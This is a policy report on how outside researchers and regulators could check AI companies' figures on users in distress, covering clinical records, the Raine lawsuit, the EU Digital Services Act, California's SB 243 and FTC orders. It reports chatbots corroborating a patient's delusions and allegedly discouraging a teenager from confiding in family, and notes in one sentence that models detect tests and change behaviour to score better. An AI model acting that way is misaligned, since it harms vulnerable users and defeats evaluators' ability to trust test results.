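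Some errors go the other way. A man who believes that ChatGPT is sending him secret orders might have believed the same of his television, and a note about his delusion doesn't show that the chatbot made him worse. The researchers stress that they have no evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot. Aarhus University's statement on the study, *New research*, describes a clear rise over time in notes that mention potentially harmful use, but Østergaard told NR Times that part of the rise probably reflects greater awareness among the staff who write the notes.

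Single cases can provide more detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. Shah and Morrin had both a clinical assessment and excerpts from his chats, in which the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Together these are better evidence about one person than any classifier could produce. But a drug had triggered his psychosis, so the chatbot's contribution is still uncertain.

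Clinics could improve the evidence by asking every patient about chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, notes that estimates for people in treatment are largely absent. Shaddy Saba, a clinical social worker at New York University, told Mills Rodrigo that not asking is "flying blind". Better records would still only show the share of patients who use chatbots, while the companies report the share of users who are unwell. To convert one figure into the other, researchers would need to know how many users never become patients.

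### Court files

Lawsuits can reveal how a company's own systems flagged a user's messages, which none of the other sources show. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. They also allege that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

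These are the family's allegations, not a court's findings. If they are accurate, OpenAI's software detected him and the failure came afterward. A prevalence figure doesn't measure what happens after detection.

The alleged scores also show how much a threshold can matter. A company that counted messages would count 377 at the lowest threshold and 23 at the highest, a 16-fold difference. If it counted users, it would count him once at either threshold. A count of users is therefore less sensitive to the threshold for people who write about suicide often, but it remains sensitive for someone who writes a single ambiguous message.

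The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, advised the family's lawyers. It writes that, according to the filings, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did and discouraged him from talking to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and has told the court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be correct, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and undermine that advice in the next.

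Court files are a poor guide to how often chatbot conversations end in harm, because they contain the worst outcomes. To sue, a family has to find the chats, suspect the chatbot and hire a lawyer. Someone who told ChatGPT about a suicide plan, got a good reply and phoned a friend has no reason to sue. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an article on a suicide prevention website, sets a headline about the lawsuits beside one about the million users who talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week. It presents the possibility that so many people turn to AI for this as hopeful but also horrifying, because ChatGPT has responded harmfully to some of them.

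Outsiders could still test a company's figure indirectly through a lawsuit. If a court ordered OpenAI to hand over documents on how it produced the October 2025 percentages, and those documents became public, outsiders might learn the error rates that the company left out.

### The complaint about "grantwashing"

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) announced up to $2 million for independent research. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, argue that such programs help the company's reputation more than they help science. They use *grantwashing* to mean spending a small sum on research that is bound to fail because the company withholds the information and resources the researchers need.

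Part of their case is that the grants are small. OpenAI offered between $5,000 and $100,000 per project, while the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. The whole $2 million would pay for about three grants of that size. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications and could fund 20 if each grant were the maximum amount. At an assumed cost of $5 per respondent, the survey of 64,000 users described above would cost $320,000, more than three times the largest grant.

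Matias and Epps also cite a precedent from 2019, when Meta gave six scientists grants of $50,000 each to study safety and well-being on Instagram. According to a court ruling they quote, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing the company's own researchers to change their work to limit Meta's legal liability. Scientists who accept company money can also lose the trust of the people they need to study. In their own research, Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to anyone it funds.

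The claim that small studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results is too strong. The Stanford-led team received a gift and free use of models from OpenAI, then published damaging evidence, most of it about ChatGPT. A small grant can fund useful work, and scientists who accept one can still criticize the donor.

The complaint about records is much stronger. Moore and colleagues had to recruit participants through a support group, journalists and public announcements, although OpenAI believed it could identify hundreds of thousands of relevant users every week. No amount of funding would have given the team a random sample of those users. A team testing a prevalence figure would be better off with $100,000 and access to OpenAI's data than with $10 million and no access.

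OpenAI has since increased its funding, committing $5 million to independent studies of people aged 13 to 17 in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). Matias and Epps would prefer AI companies to give 3 to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, following the Human Genome Project, which set aside a similar share of its annual budget for ethical, legal and social questions. They also want a data access program that protects users' privacy.

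### Sharing conversations

The Center for Humane Technology made a fuller case for shared data in August 2026. Researchers told the organization that their main obstacle was a lack of records that follow real users over weeks and months. It argues that the usual substitutes are biased, because people who donate their chats may not resemble those who don't, and public collections such as WildChat consist largely of conversations with obsolete models. A newer problem affects tests with simulated users, as AI models increasingly detect that they are being tested and change their behavior to score better.

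It proposes that researchers pursue two solutions. One is a much larger donation scheme, and it cites the example of UK Biobank, where half a million volunteers let approved scientists study their health data. Such a scheme would not need the companies' cooperation, but it would still cover only volunteers. About 5% of the people UK Biobank invited took part, and they were healthier than the general population.

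The other solution is for the companies to let researchers query their data. Sentinel, the US drug regulator's system for monitoring the safety of medicines, works this way. Hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send questions and get back only the answers. AI companies could each run the same classifier on a random sample of their users and return only the counts, which would make OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures much easier to compare. People would still have to read some conversations to measure the classifier's error rates.

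Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized records of harmful incidents and of borderline cases, which could reveal early warning signs. Stanford University's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy summary by members of the same team, makes a narrower recommendation that companies give outside auditors access to their models. Auditors could then test more replies, but they would not learn how many users are in distress.

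#### The privacy objection

A company can reasonably object that these conversations are among the most private texts people write. Removing users' names may not be enough to protect them. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters identified a woman in Georgia from what she had looked up. Chats are longer and more revealing than searches. They also describe other people, such as a husband or a suicidal friend, who never agreed to appear in a dataset. The Stanford-led team removed identifying details from its 19 chat histories and still decided not to release them in full.

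Sharing could also change what people write, because some users would stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew that strangers might read their messages. The prevalence figure would then fall without any drop in distress. Some of the young people who told no one they had asked a chatbot for advice might be among the first to stop.

These are strong reasons not to publish conversations, but weaker reasons to refuse all outside checks. OpenAI already runs software over private messages and has employees who read some of them, so a few independent people might be able to do the same under equally strict rules. A US court ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs in a copyright case 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, despite the company's privacy objections. Sentinel's design avoids handing over records, though a query that returned very small groups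 could still expose someone.

#### Partnerships with universities

Some outside researchers already have access to the companies' data. The MIT Media Lab worked with OpenAI on the 2025 study of emotional use, and David Deming, a Harvard economist, worked with OpenAI staff that year on a study of what people use ChatGPT for. Two of the four researchers who measured disempowerment in conversations with Claude work outside Anthropic. These projects show that a company can let outsiders help analyze very many conversations without publishing them. Much of what is known about how people use chatbots also comes from these projects.

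A partnership is still a weak check on the company that grants it. The Center for Humane Technology notes that such arrangements are one-off and limited in time, that researchers need contacts inside the company to request one, and that they have to trust the company to supply complete data. Researchers who hope for a second project may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company. Company employees co-authored all three studies, and none tested OpenAI's October 2025 percentages.

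### Whether outside evidence brackets the figures

Outside evidence gives a very wide range for suicidal planning. Between 0.035% and 1.8% of American adults are planning suicide in an average week, depending on how long people's plans last. About 3% of young Americans consult a chatbot about their mental health at least weekly, and Moore and colleagues cite a British estimate that 8% of adults use AI for emotional purposes each week. Mills Rodrigo cites a survey in which 52% of Americans use chatbots every week, so the 3% and 8% become roughly 6% and 15% of chatbot users. If suicidal users are twice as likely as others to seek this kind of support, about 12% or 31% of them do so each week.

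Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.004% of users, and the two high ones give about 0.55%. The calculation assumes that everyone who is planning suicide and turns to a chatbot for support mentions the plan, so both ends of the range are too high. It also mixes countries and age groups, although suicidal thoughts seem to be about as common in Germany as in the United States, at around 6% of adults a year according to *Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany*. OpenAI's 0.15% is within the range, but so are 0.01% and 0.5%. Outsiders could therefore detect a figure that was wildly wrong, but not one that was off by a factor of three.

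Outsiders can't give a useful range for psychosis and mania. Donated chats and psychiatric notes show that at least hundreds of people have had delusions involving chatbots, while OpenAI's figure implies that 560,000 users show signs of illness in a week. Surveys can't easily provide a better estimate, because people with a delusion usually don't recognize it as one.

Emotional reliance is the condition that a survey could measure better than a company's software. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship. That is about a hundred times OpenAI's 0.15% for heightened attachment, but people can use a chatbot for company without depending on it. A survey of randomly chosen ChatGPT users could ask whether they had stopped seeing friends or missed work because of the chatbot. OpenAI can learn this from messages only if users mention it.

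## The EU Digital Services Act as a model for checking the figures

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to publish error rates for their automated moderation, pay for an outside audit every year and open internal data to approved researchers. Nobody outside OpenAI has had error rates, an audit or internal data for its figures on distress. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had classed ChatGPT as a *very large online search engine* under the Act (press release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties this brings.

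ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026, includes no other chatbot, so these rules do not cover Claude, Character.AI or Google's Gemini app. The Commission can also investigate a chatbot that is part of a designated service. In May 2024 it demanded information from Microsoft about the generative AI features in Bing, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X.

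### Whether a chatbot fits the Act

The strictest rules apply to services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly users for ChatGPT in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission now lists 159.1 million. Both figures include only people who used ChatGPT's search function, as Euronews (2025) noted of the earlier one, so they leave out people who only talk to the chatbot.

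OpenAI counts search users because of how the Act classifies services. An online platform stores what its users post and spreads it to the public, while a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they can't go on is doing neither. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web.

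Commentators disagree about whether the designation covers ordinary conversation. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers only ChatGPT's retrieval function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it may cover conversation too, because the Commission does not seem to have separated ChatGPT's functions. Even if it did, OpenAI must assess risks from the search engine's "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. The Commission has not published its decision on ChatGPT. Tobias Mast of Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, expects the consequences to depend on how regulators apply rules written for other kinds of service.

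The narrow reading, under which regulators could examine only conversations where ChatGPT searches the web, would distort a distress statistic. Suppose ChatGPT searches the web in one in ten conversations about suicide. Regulators would then see many people looking up a helpline or a clinic's opening hours, and few who just wanted to talk.

The threshold is also based on the number of people who use a service, not the risk to each of them. A companion app with 2 million weekly users in the EU, 5% of them emotionally reliant on it, would have 100,000 such users. If ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in the EU, OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would put the number at 150,000. The numbers are similar, but only ChatGPT would face an audit. A companion app that neither searches the web nor publishes what its users write might not count as a search engine or an online platform under the Act, however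 large it grew.

### Error rates for automated moderation

Article 15 of the Act comes closest to requiring the accuracy figures that OpenAI left out of its October 2025 post. The final text (Council of the EU, 2022) requires companies to report on their content moderation at least once a year and to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Designated services must report every six months. OpenAI's first report on this schedule is due around March 2027.

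However, the Act defines content moderation as detecting and dealing with material that is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The message "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" is not illegal and doesn't break the terms, so OpenAI could report how accurately its software blocks forbidden requests and leave out the software that detects despair. The definition also covers only what users provide, so it excludes the model's undesired responses.

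ChatGPT's classification as a search engine creates another gap. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report accuracy indicators for their automated tools separately for each official EU language in which they use them, but this provision does not mention search engines. If OpenAI's software detected distress well in English and badly in Latvian, the company could publish a single average across languages.

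Even where Article 15 clearly applies, it does not define "rate of error". In the earlier invented example, a classifier catches 80 of 100 true cases in 100,000 conversations and wrongly flags 200 others. This time, two of the wrongly flagged users also complain, and the company reverses its decision.

| What the company calls its error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all conversations (220 of 100,000) | 0.22% |
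| Flags reversed after a complaint (2 of 280) | 0.7% |
| True cases missed (20 of 100) | 20% |
| Flags that are wrong (200 of 280) | 71% |

All four are correct, and a company that wanted to look good would choose one of the first two.

Some social media platforms have used this freedom to base the error rates in their reports on successful appeals. These rates cover only removals that a user noticed and contested, and omit posts that the software missed. This method would be nearly useless for a distress statistic, because users whom OpenAI counts as suicidal without telling them have no decision to appeal.

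Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci checked the platforms' reports against an EU database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. They examined 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The Commission has since introduced standard templates for the reports, and companies had to start collecting data in the new format in July 2025.

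Templates make a missing number easy to spot. They may help less with figures on distress, where McBain and colleagues got a 23-fold difference by changing only the definition of a case. A useful template would have to fix that definition as well as the table's layout.

### Risk assessments

Article 34 applies to distress more directly. It requires designated services to assess at least once a year whether their design, or the way people use them, creates serious risks to users' physical and mental well-being. They must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and account for differences between regions and languages. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request.

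The article doesn't require a percentage, but judging how probable a harm is would be hard without estimating how many users are vulnerable to it. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to repeat its October 2025 measurement for the assessment. The article is about harm, though, which a count of suicidal users doesn't measure.

Article 8 of the Act rules out any general duty to monitor what users write, so a company might object that it is not obliged to search private chats. But estimating prevalence requires only a random sample.

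A service must also assess the risks before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. It is unclear whether a new model counts as such a feature. If it does, a service would have to write an assessment before releasing a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's self-harm test, and regulators could ask to see the assessment.

The Commission has shown that it will reject a risk assessment with poor evidence. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had relied on general industry information instead of details about its own site. That investigation led to a €200 million fine in May 2026. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design, partly because TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night.

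The TikTok case is the better precedent for chatbots. The Commission objected that TikTok's assessment left out data the company had that were relevant to its users' mental well-being. OpenAI has similar data. It has counted users with signs of suicidal planning, and it can measure how many teenagers talk to ChatGPT for over three hours straight. After January 2027, an assessment that left out those figures would be open to the same criticism.

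### Audits

Article 37 requires the company to give an auditor access to all relevant data and premises and to answer the auditor's questions. This is much better access than Moore and colleagues had when they collected 19 chat histories from volunteers. An auditor could draw a sample of conversations, have clinicians read them and calculate how often OpenAI's software was wrong.

But the auditor judges whether the company has met its duties under the Act, and none of those duties covers the accuracy of a blog post. The audit would cover the 0.15% figure if OpenAI used it in its risk assessment, for example to argue that suicidal conversations are rare. The auditor would then have a reason to ask for the error rates.

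The rules on independence are fairly strict, though the company still chooses and pays the audit firm. The firm can't have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and it can't accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

The first audit reports on social media and other large services came out in late 2024, and critics found them less thorough than they had hoped. Where the Act is vague, such as on what makes a safety measure "reasonable", auditors often used the company's own interpretation. Some also declined to give an opinion on matters the Commission was already investigating, where an independent view would have been most useful. In March 2025, civil society groups complained that the risk assessments published alongside the audits contained too little data to show whether the companies' measures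 worked.

Relying on the company's interpretation would seriously weaken an audit of a distress statistic. If OpenAI defined a case as an explicit statement of a plan, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI's software reliably finds such statements and never ask about users who only hint at a plan.

Publication is slow. Under Article 42, a company must publish its risk assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. The first group of services, designated in April 2023, published theirs about 19 months later. At the same pace, ChatGPT's first reports would appear in spring 2028.

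The company may also remove details that are confidential, would weaken its security or could harm users, as long as it gives regulators the full version and an explanation. OpenAI could reasonably withhold the phrases that trigger a flag, because some people would avoid them. That reason wouldn't justify withholding its software's sensitivity, since no one can use a percentage to evade detection.

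### One request for data, step by step

Article 40 could provide the strongest check because it lets independent researchers produce their own estimates. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure.

Suppose an epidemiologist at the University of Vienna wants to re-estimate the share of ChatGPT's EU users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. She could start with the catalogue of available data that OpenAI will have to publish, which should cover the risks named in the company's risk assessment. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, but she may ask for data it leaves out.

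She then applies through an EU website. She has to prove that she belongs to a research organization, declare that she is independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose her funding, and promise to publish the results free of charge. If she had one of OpenAI's research grants, she would have to disclose it, and the regulator might conclude that she was not independent. She must also show that she needs the data and can keep them safe.

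Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on the application because OpenAI's EU establishment is in Ireland. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the researcher can apply to it directly or through the Austrian regulator, which would first assess the application and then forward it. The Irish regulator prefers the second route for researchers based in the EU because it expects many applications. If it approves hers, she becomes a *vetted researcher* for this project only, and the regulator sends OpenAI a formal request.

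| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application and send OpenAI a request | Irish regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | OpenAI | 15 days |
| Rule on those changes | Irish regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | OpenAI | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both | 40 working days |

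If every stage took the full time, nearly eight months would pass before OpenAI had to hand over anything. The regulator can refuse mediation, which would save about three months. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands, but OpenAI may go to court at any point.

#### What she should ask for

The wording of her request matters because, if she asked for a list of suicidal users, OpenAI could truthfully reply that it has no such list, and the regulator may accept that a company can't provide data that don't exist. She would do better to ask for one week of conversations from a random sample of EU users, along with the scores OpenAI's software gave those conversations, the threshold and the full definition of a case.

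The Commission's examples of data that researchers may request also include records of content moderation systems and A/B test results. A different team could therefore ask for the tests behind OpenAI's claims about undesired responses, including the test it relied on when it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### On what grounds OpenAI could object

The Act lets a company ask to change a request only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case it must propose an alternative.

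OpenAI could use the first ground for chats that users had deleted. The regulator would check whether OpenAI had good evidence for this claim and whether the gap was permanent. If people in crisis delete their chats more often than others, the researcher's estimate would be too low, and she would need to know how many chats were missing.

On the second ground, OpenAI might argue that its threshold and its instructions to the classifier are trade secrets. The regulator would weigh how likely and severe the damage from disclosure would be, and whether the conditions of access would already prevent it. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, but they may lead to stricter conditions, such as allowing the researcher to use the instructions but not publish them.

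Users' privacy is not a separate ground for objecting to a data request. The regulator considers privacy earlier, when it decides whether the researcher's safeguards are good enough and how she will see the data. OpenAI might also argue that its designation doesn't cover chats without a web search. The Act doesn't list that as a reason to amend a request either, so the dispute would probably end up in court.

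#### How she could study private chats

The regulator can require a *secure processing environment*, a closed computer system that OpenAI or a third party runs. The researcher would log in under her own name and analyze the conversations there, but could not take copies away. The operator would have to log who opened what and provide enough computing power. OpenAI could not limit her to its own analysis tools unless that limit was in the request. It would also have to supply documentation such as codebooks and records of changes to its software.

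Conversations about suicide reveal information about people's health, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The delegated regulation gives the company a legal basis for providing such data without asking each user for consent. The researcher needs her own legal basis, and for a study like this she would almost certainly have to write a formal assessment of the risks to the people concerned.

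Suppose the request covers 1,000 users whom OpenAI's software flagged for suicidal planning and 10,000 it didn't flag. At 22 messages each, that is 242,000 messages, or about 670 hours of reading at ten seconds a message. A small team of clinicians could do this, but they would spend nearly all their time reading messages from people who aren't suicidal, and the regulator might consider that disproportionate. The researcher could instead have a language model inside the closed system screen every conversation first, and give the clinicians only the doubtful ones and a small random sample of the rest. She would then have to estimate how many cases the model missed.

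Suppose the software flags 0.15% of EU users, and the clinicians confirm 700 of the 1,000 flagged users and find no cases among the 10,000 others. Correct flags would account for about 0.105% of users and missed cases for up to 0.03% more, so the true share would be between roughly 0.10% and 0.14%. That range is far narrower than the one from surveys, in which both 0.01% and 0.5% were plausible.

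The result would apply only to the EU, because the Act gives access for studying risks there. It would also describe only the week she sampled, so it could not show whether OpenAI's worldwide figure was right in October 2025. But if OpenAI published its own estimate for the same week and region, she could test it directly.

### How researcher access has worked so far

Vetted access is too new to have a long record. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe one project under way by September 2026: the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether the AI summaries in Google Search take readers away from news sites. The project shows that the procedure can lead to real data, but no team is publicly known to have obtained private conversations this way, and the Google study concerns a much less sensitive subject.

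Outsiders can only partly follow how the procedure is working. The regulator must publish an overview of every request it sends to a company, including the topic, the data and the conditions of access, but it has no such duty for applications it turns down. A tally from the public website would therefore leave out rejected applications.

The better-known disputes are over publicly visible data, such as posts, which Article 40 also lets researchers get by applying directly to the company. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists the conditions, which are lighter because no regulator has to vet the researcher first. Companies have still resisted, and *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes platforms increasingly restricting access to data, partly to stop rival AI companies from training on it.

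Of the three large social media companies in these disputes, the Commission has fined only X. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025, in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. The three grounds were researcher access, X's paid verification badges and its archive of advertisements. On researcher access, the Commission found that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data themselves and that its application process made access needlessly difficult.

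In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's data access procedures were so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. TikTok replied that the demands put the DSA in direct tension with data protection law. More than a year later, the Commission's list showed no fine for either company.

Enforcement has been slow even where it succeeded. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, imposed the fine almost two years later and accepted the company's corrective plan in July 2026. A chatbot company that behaved the same way from January 2027 could delay researchers until the second half of 2029. By then it would have replaced its models many times, and researchers could learn little about the current product from a 2027 estimate.

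These cases are only a rough guide to what would happen with chatbots, because X, Meta and TikTok were resisting requests for posts that anyone could read. Hardly any ChatGPT conversations are public except those that users share by link, and few people share conversations about dying. Researchers would therefore get little more from the simpler right, which covers public data, than they already have in collections such as WildChat. They would have to rely on vetted access, which regulators have tested least, and a chatbot company could make a much stronger version of TikTok's data protection argument.

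Article 40 also gives regulators a quicker option, letting the Commission and the Irish regulator demand any data they need to check a company's compliance. From January 2027, if OpenAI cites a distress figure in its risk assessment, they could ask for the definition, the threshold and the results of any test against human readers, without reading any chats. They would also learn if OpenAI had never run such a test. But the Act lets them use the answer only to check compliance, so the public might not see it.

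## Reporting duties in the United States and elsewhere

American researchers have no right of access to chatbot companies' data like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, will soon require companies to report a figure related to suicidal users each year, and a state office to publish it. The governor signed the bill two weeks before OpenAI released its percentages.

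### What SB 243 requires

The law covers *companion chatbots*, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, as well as some voice-controlled speakers and video game characters.

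The law doesn't settle whether general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are covered. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 version of the bill, contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. But it also quotes a complaint from TechNet, a technology trade group, that the bill's definition covers general-purpose models anyway. TechNet asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets a "social need", a phrase that remains in the final text. The law seems more likely to cover them than not, because the test is what a chatbot can do, and OpenAI itself counts users who may be too attached to ChatGPT. If the law is read to exclude general-purpose chatbots, California's figures will leave out the most widely used one.

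In California, a company that offers a companion chatbot must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. From 1 July 2027, the company must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report describes the company's protocols and gives the number of crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026.

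The report may include "only" this information. The restriction probably exists to protect users' privacy, but it also excludes the number of users and the software's error rates, so nobody can calculate a prevalence from the report alone. The law doesn't specify whether to count referrals in California or worldwide. Two companies could therefore count differently and both comply.

SB 243 also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but this provision doesn't define "evidence-based", set a minimum accuracy or require anyone to publish the measurement. A company could design its classifier with clinicians, never test how many people the classifier misses and still argue that it had complied.

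#### What the Legislature dropped

The July 2025 version of California's bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It would also have required regular independent audits and a published summary. By September, the Legislature had replaced the count of detections with a count of referrals, and the final law omits both the audits and the count of times the chatbot raised the subject. TechNet and other trade groups had argued that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models with little benefit to users.

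The count of detections would have had most of the same faults as the count of referrals. The second count, of times the chatbot brought up suicide, was more original because it measured something the chatbot did. It would also have been hard to interpret, because a chatbot that gently asks a despairing user whether they are thinking of suicide has brought up the subject, and clinicians often recommend asking. Losing the audits mattered more, since an auditor could have checked either number.

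### Why a count of referrals is a poor measure

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in California, and 20,000 of them (0.2%) express suicidal thoughts during the year. The company's software detects half of them and shows each person a crisis banner twice, so the company reports 20,000 referrals. The next year it reports 30,000. Any one of the changes in the table could explain the increase.

| What changed in the second year | Share of users who express suicidal thoughts | Referrals |
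|---|---|---|
| The number of users grew to 15 million | 0.2% | 30,000 |
| More users became suicidal | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| The software detected 75% of them instead of 50% | 0.2% | 30,000 |
| Each detected person saw three banners instead of two | 0.2% | 30,000 |
| The banner also appeared 10,000 times by mistake | 0.2% | 30,000 |

Users were in more distress in only one of the five cases. In the third row, the company got better at finding people in danger, yet a newspaper could report that suicidal conversations had risen by half. Changes can also cancel out. If the share of suicidal users doubled while the software's sensitivity halved, the company would report the same number.

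The law also gives companies a reason to show the banner more often. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a company could lose far more money by failing to refer a suicidal user than by showing an unnecessary banner. The count may therefore rise as companies become more cautious.

It is also unclear what a company should count as a referral. In the study of the therapy app Ash, the chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases the safety classifier had missed. A company would leave out these 77 if it counted only banners, but include them if it counted every mention of a helpline.

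The figure will still have some use. If a company with millions of users reported only 12 referrals, its detection would almost certainly be failing. If companies also published their number of Californian users, the number of different people they referred and the share of referrals that clinicians judged correct, readers could begin to estimate prevalence.

### Anthropic's published protocol

Anthropic has published *Anthropic's Protocol for Addressing Expressions of Suicidal Ideation, Suicide, and Self-Harm Risk*, which doesn't mention SB 243 but contains the kind of detail the law requires companies to publish. It describes the crisis banner on Claude.ai, which directs users to services in their region through a partner, ThroughLine.

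Anthropic's protocol contains no statistics, and its only figures are helpline numbers and the minimum age for users (18). Anthropic writes that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems, but the protocol doesn't include the results. Under "Evidence-based Methods" it lists in-house expertise, advice from partners, existing frameworks and industry best practice. These are reasonable ways to design a system, but none of them measures how often the system is wrong. Since SB 243 requires only "details", a protocol without numbers probably complies.

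The protocol also shows why the referral count will be hard to produce. SB 243 requires a count of referrals made because a user expressed suicidal thoughts, but Anthropic's banner also appears for fiction, and its systems look for people who want advice on helping someone else. Anthropic could report every banner, including those shown to fiction writers, or use more software to separate them out, which would introduce more errors. A company whose banner never appears for fiction would report a lower number for the same users.

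### Adam's Law

California passed a second chatbot law in 2026, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. The law requires companies to study the risks to children but does not change the annual report required by SB 243, according to the full text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

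From July 2027, a company must assess these risks before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The assessment must summarize the results of any tests for each type of harm, describe the methods and cite the public benchmarks the company consulted. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why. These requirements would produce better evidence than a count of banners, but the company has to publish only a "high-level description" of its protections, not the assessment itself.

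The law also brings back independent audits, which are due every two years, the first by 2029. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an April 2026 version with annual audits and reporting by the state's Attorney General. Under the final law, auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, including records from testing whether the protections work. The company publishes only a high-level summary of each audit. The Attorney General also receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many small companion apps.

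An auditor might therefore discover that a company's software misses half of suicidal teenagers, and the public might never find out. The law also doesn't require the company to estimate how many teenagers are in distress. It covers only harm caused by a child's use of a chatbot, so it excludes a teenager who was already suicidal and got a helpful reply.

Some of the law's other rules could also change published statistics. By default, it will limit a child's use of a chatbot to one hour at a time and two hours a day. OpenAI has reported that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for over three hours straight. The limits should bring that share close to zero in California, whether or not teenagers there feel any better.

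### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has demanded far more detailed figures than California will require. In September 2025, it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It issued them under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of breaking the law.

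The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer, in a report that a company official had to swear was true. Most of the questions went back to January 2022. Several of them would help someone check a statistic on distress:

- **Users:** daily and monthly active users in the United States, by month and age group.
- **Time spent:** the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes per day and per session. The 95th percentile is the level that only 5% of users exceed, so it reveals heavy use that an average can hide.
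- **Monitoring:** every assessment of "negative impacts" after release, and whether the company used classifiers, human reviewers or complaints to find them.
- **Incidents:** the date of each reply the company had linked to a negative impact, the user's age group and what the company did about it.
- **Complaints:** monthly totals by topic and age group.
- **Research:** studies and A/B tests that looked for a link between the product and a negative impact.

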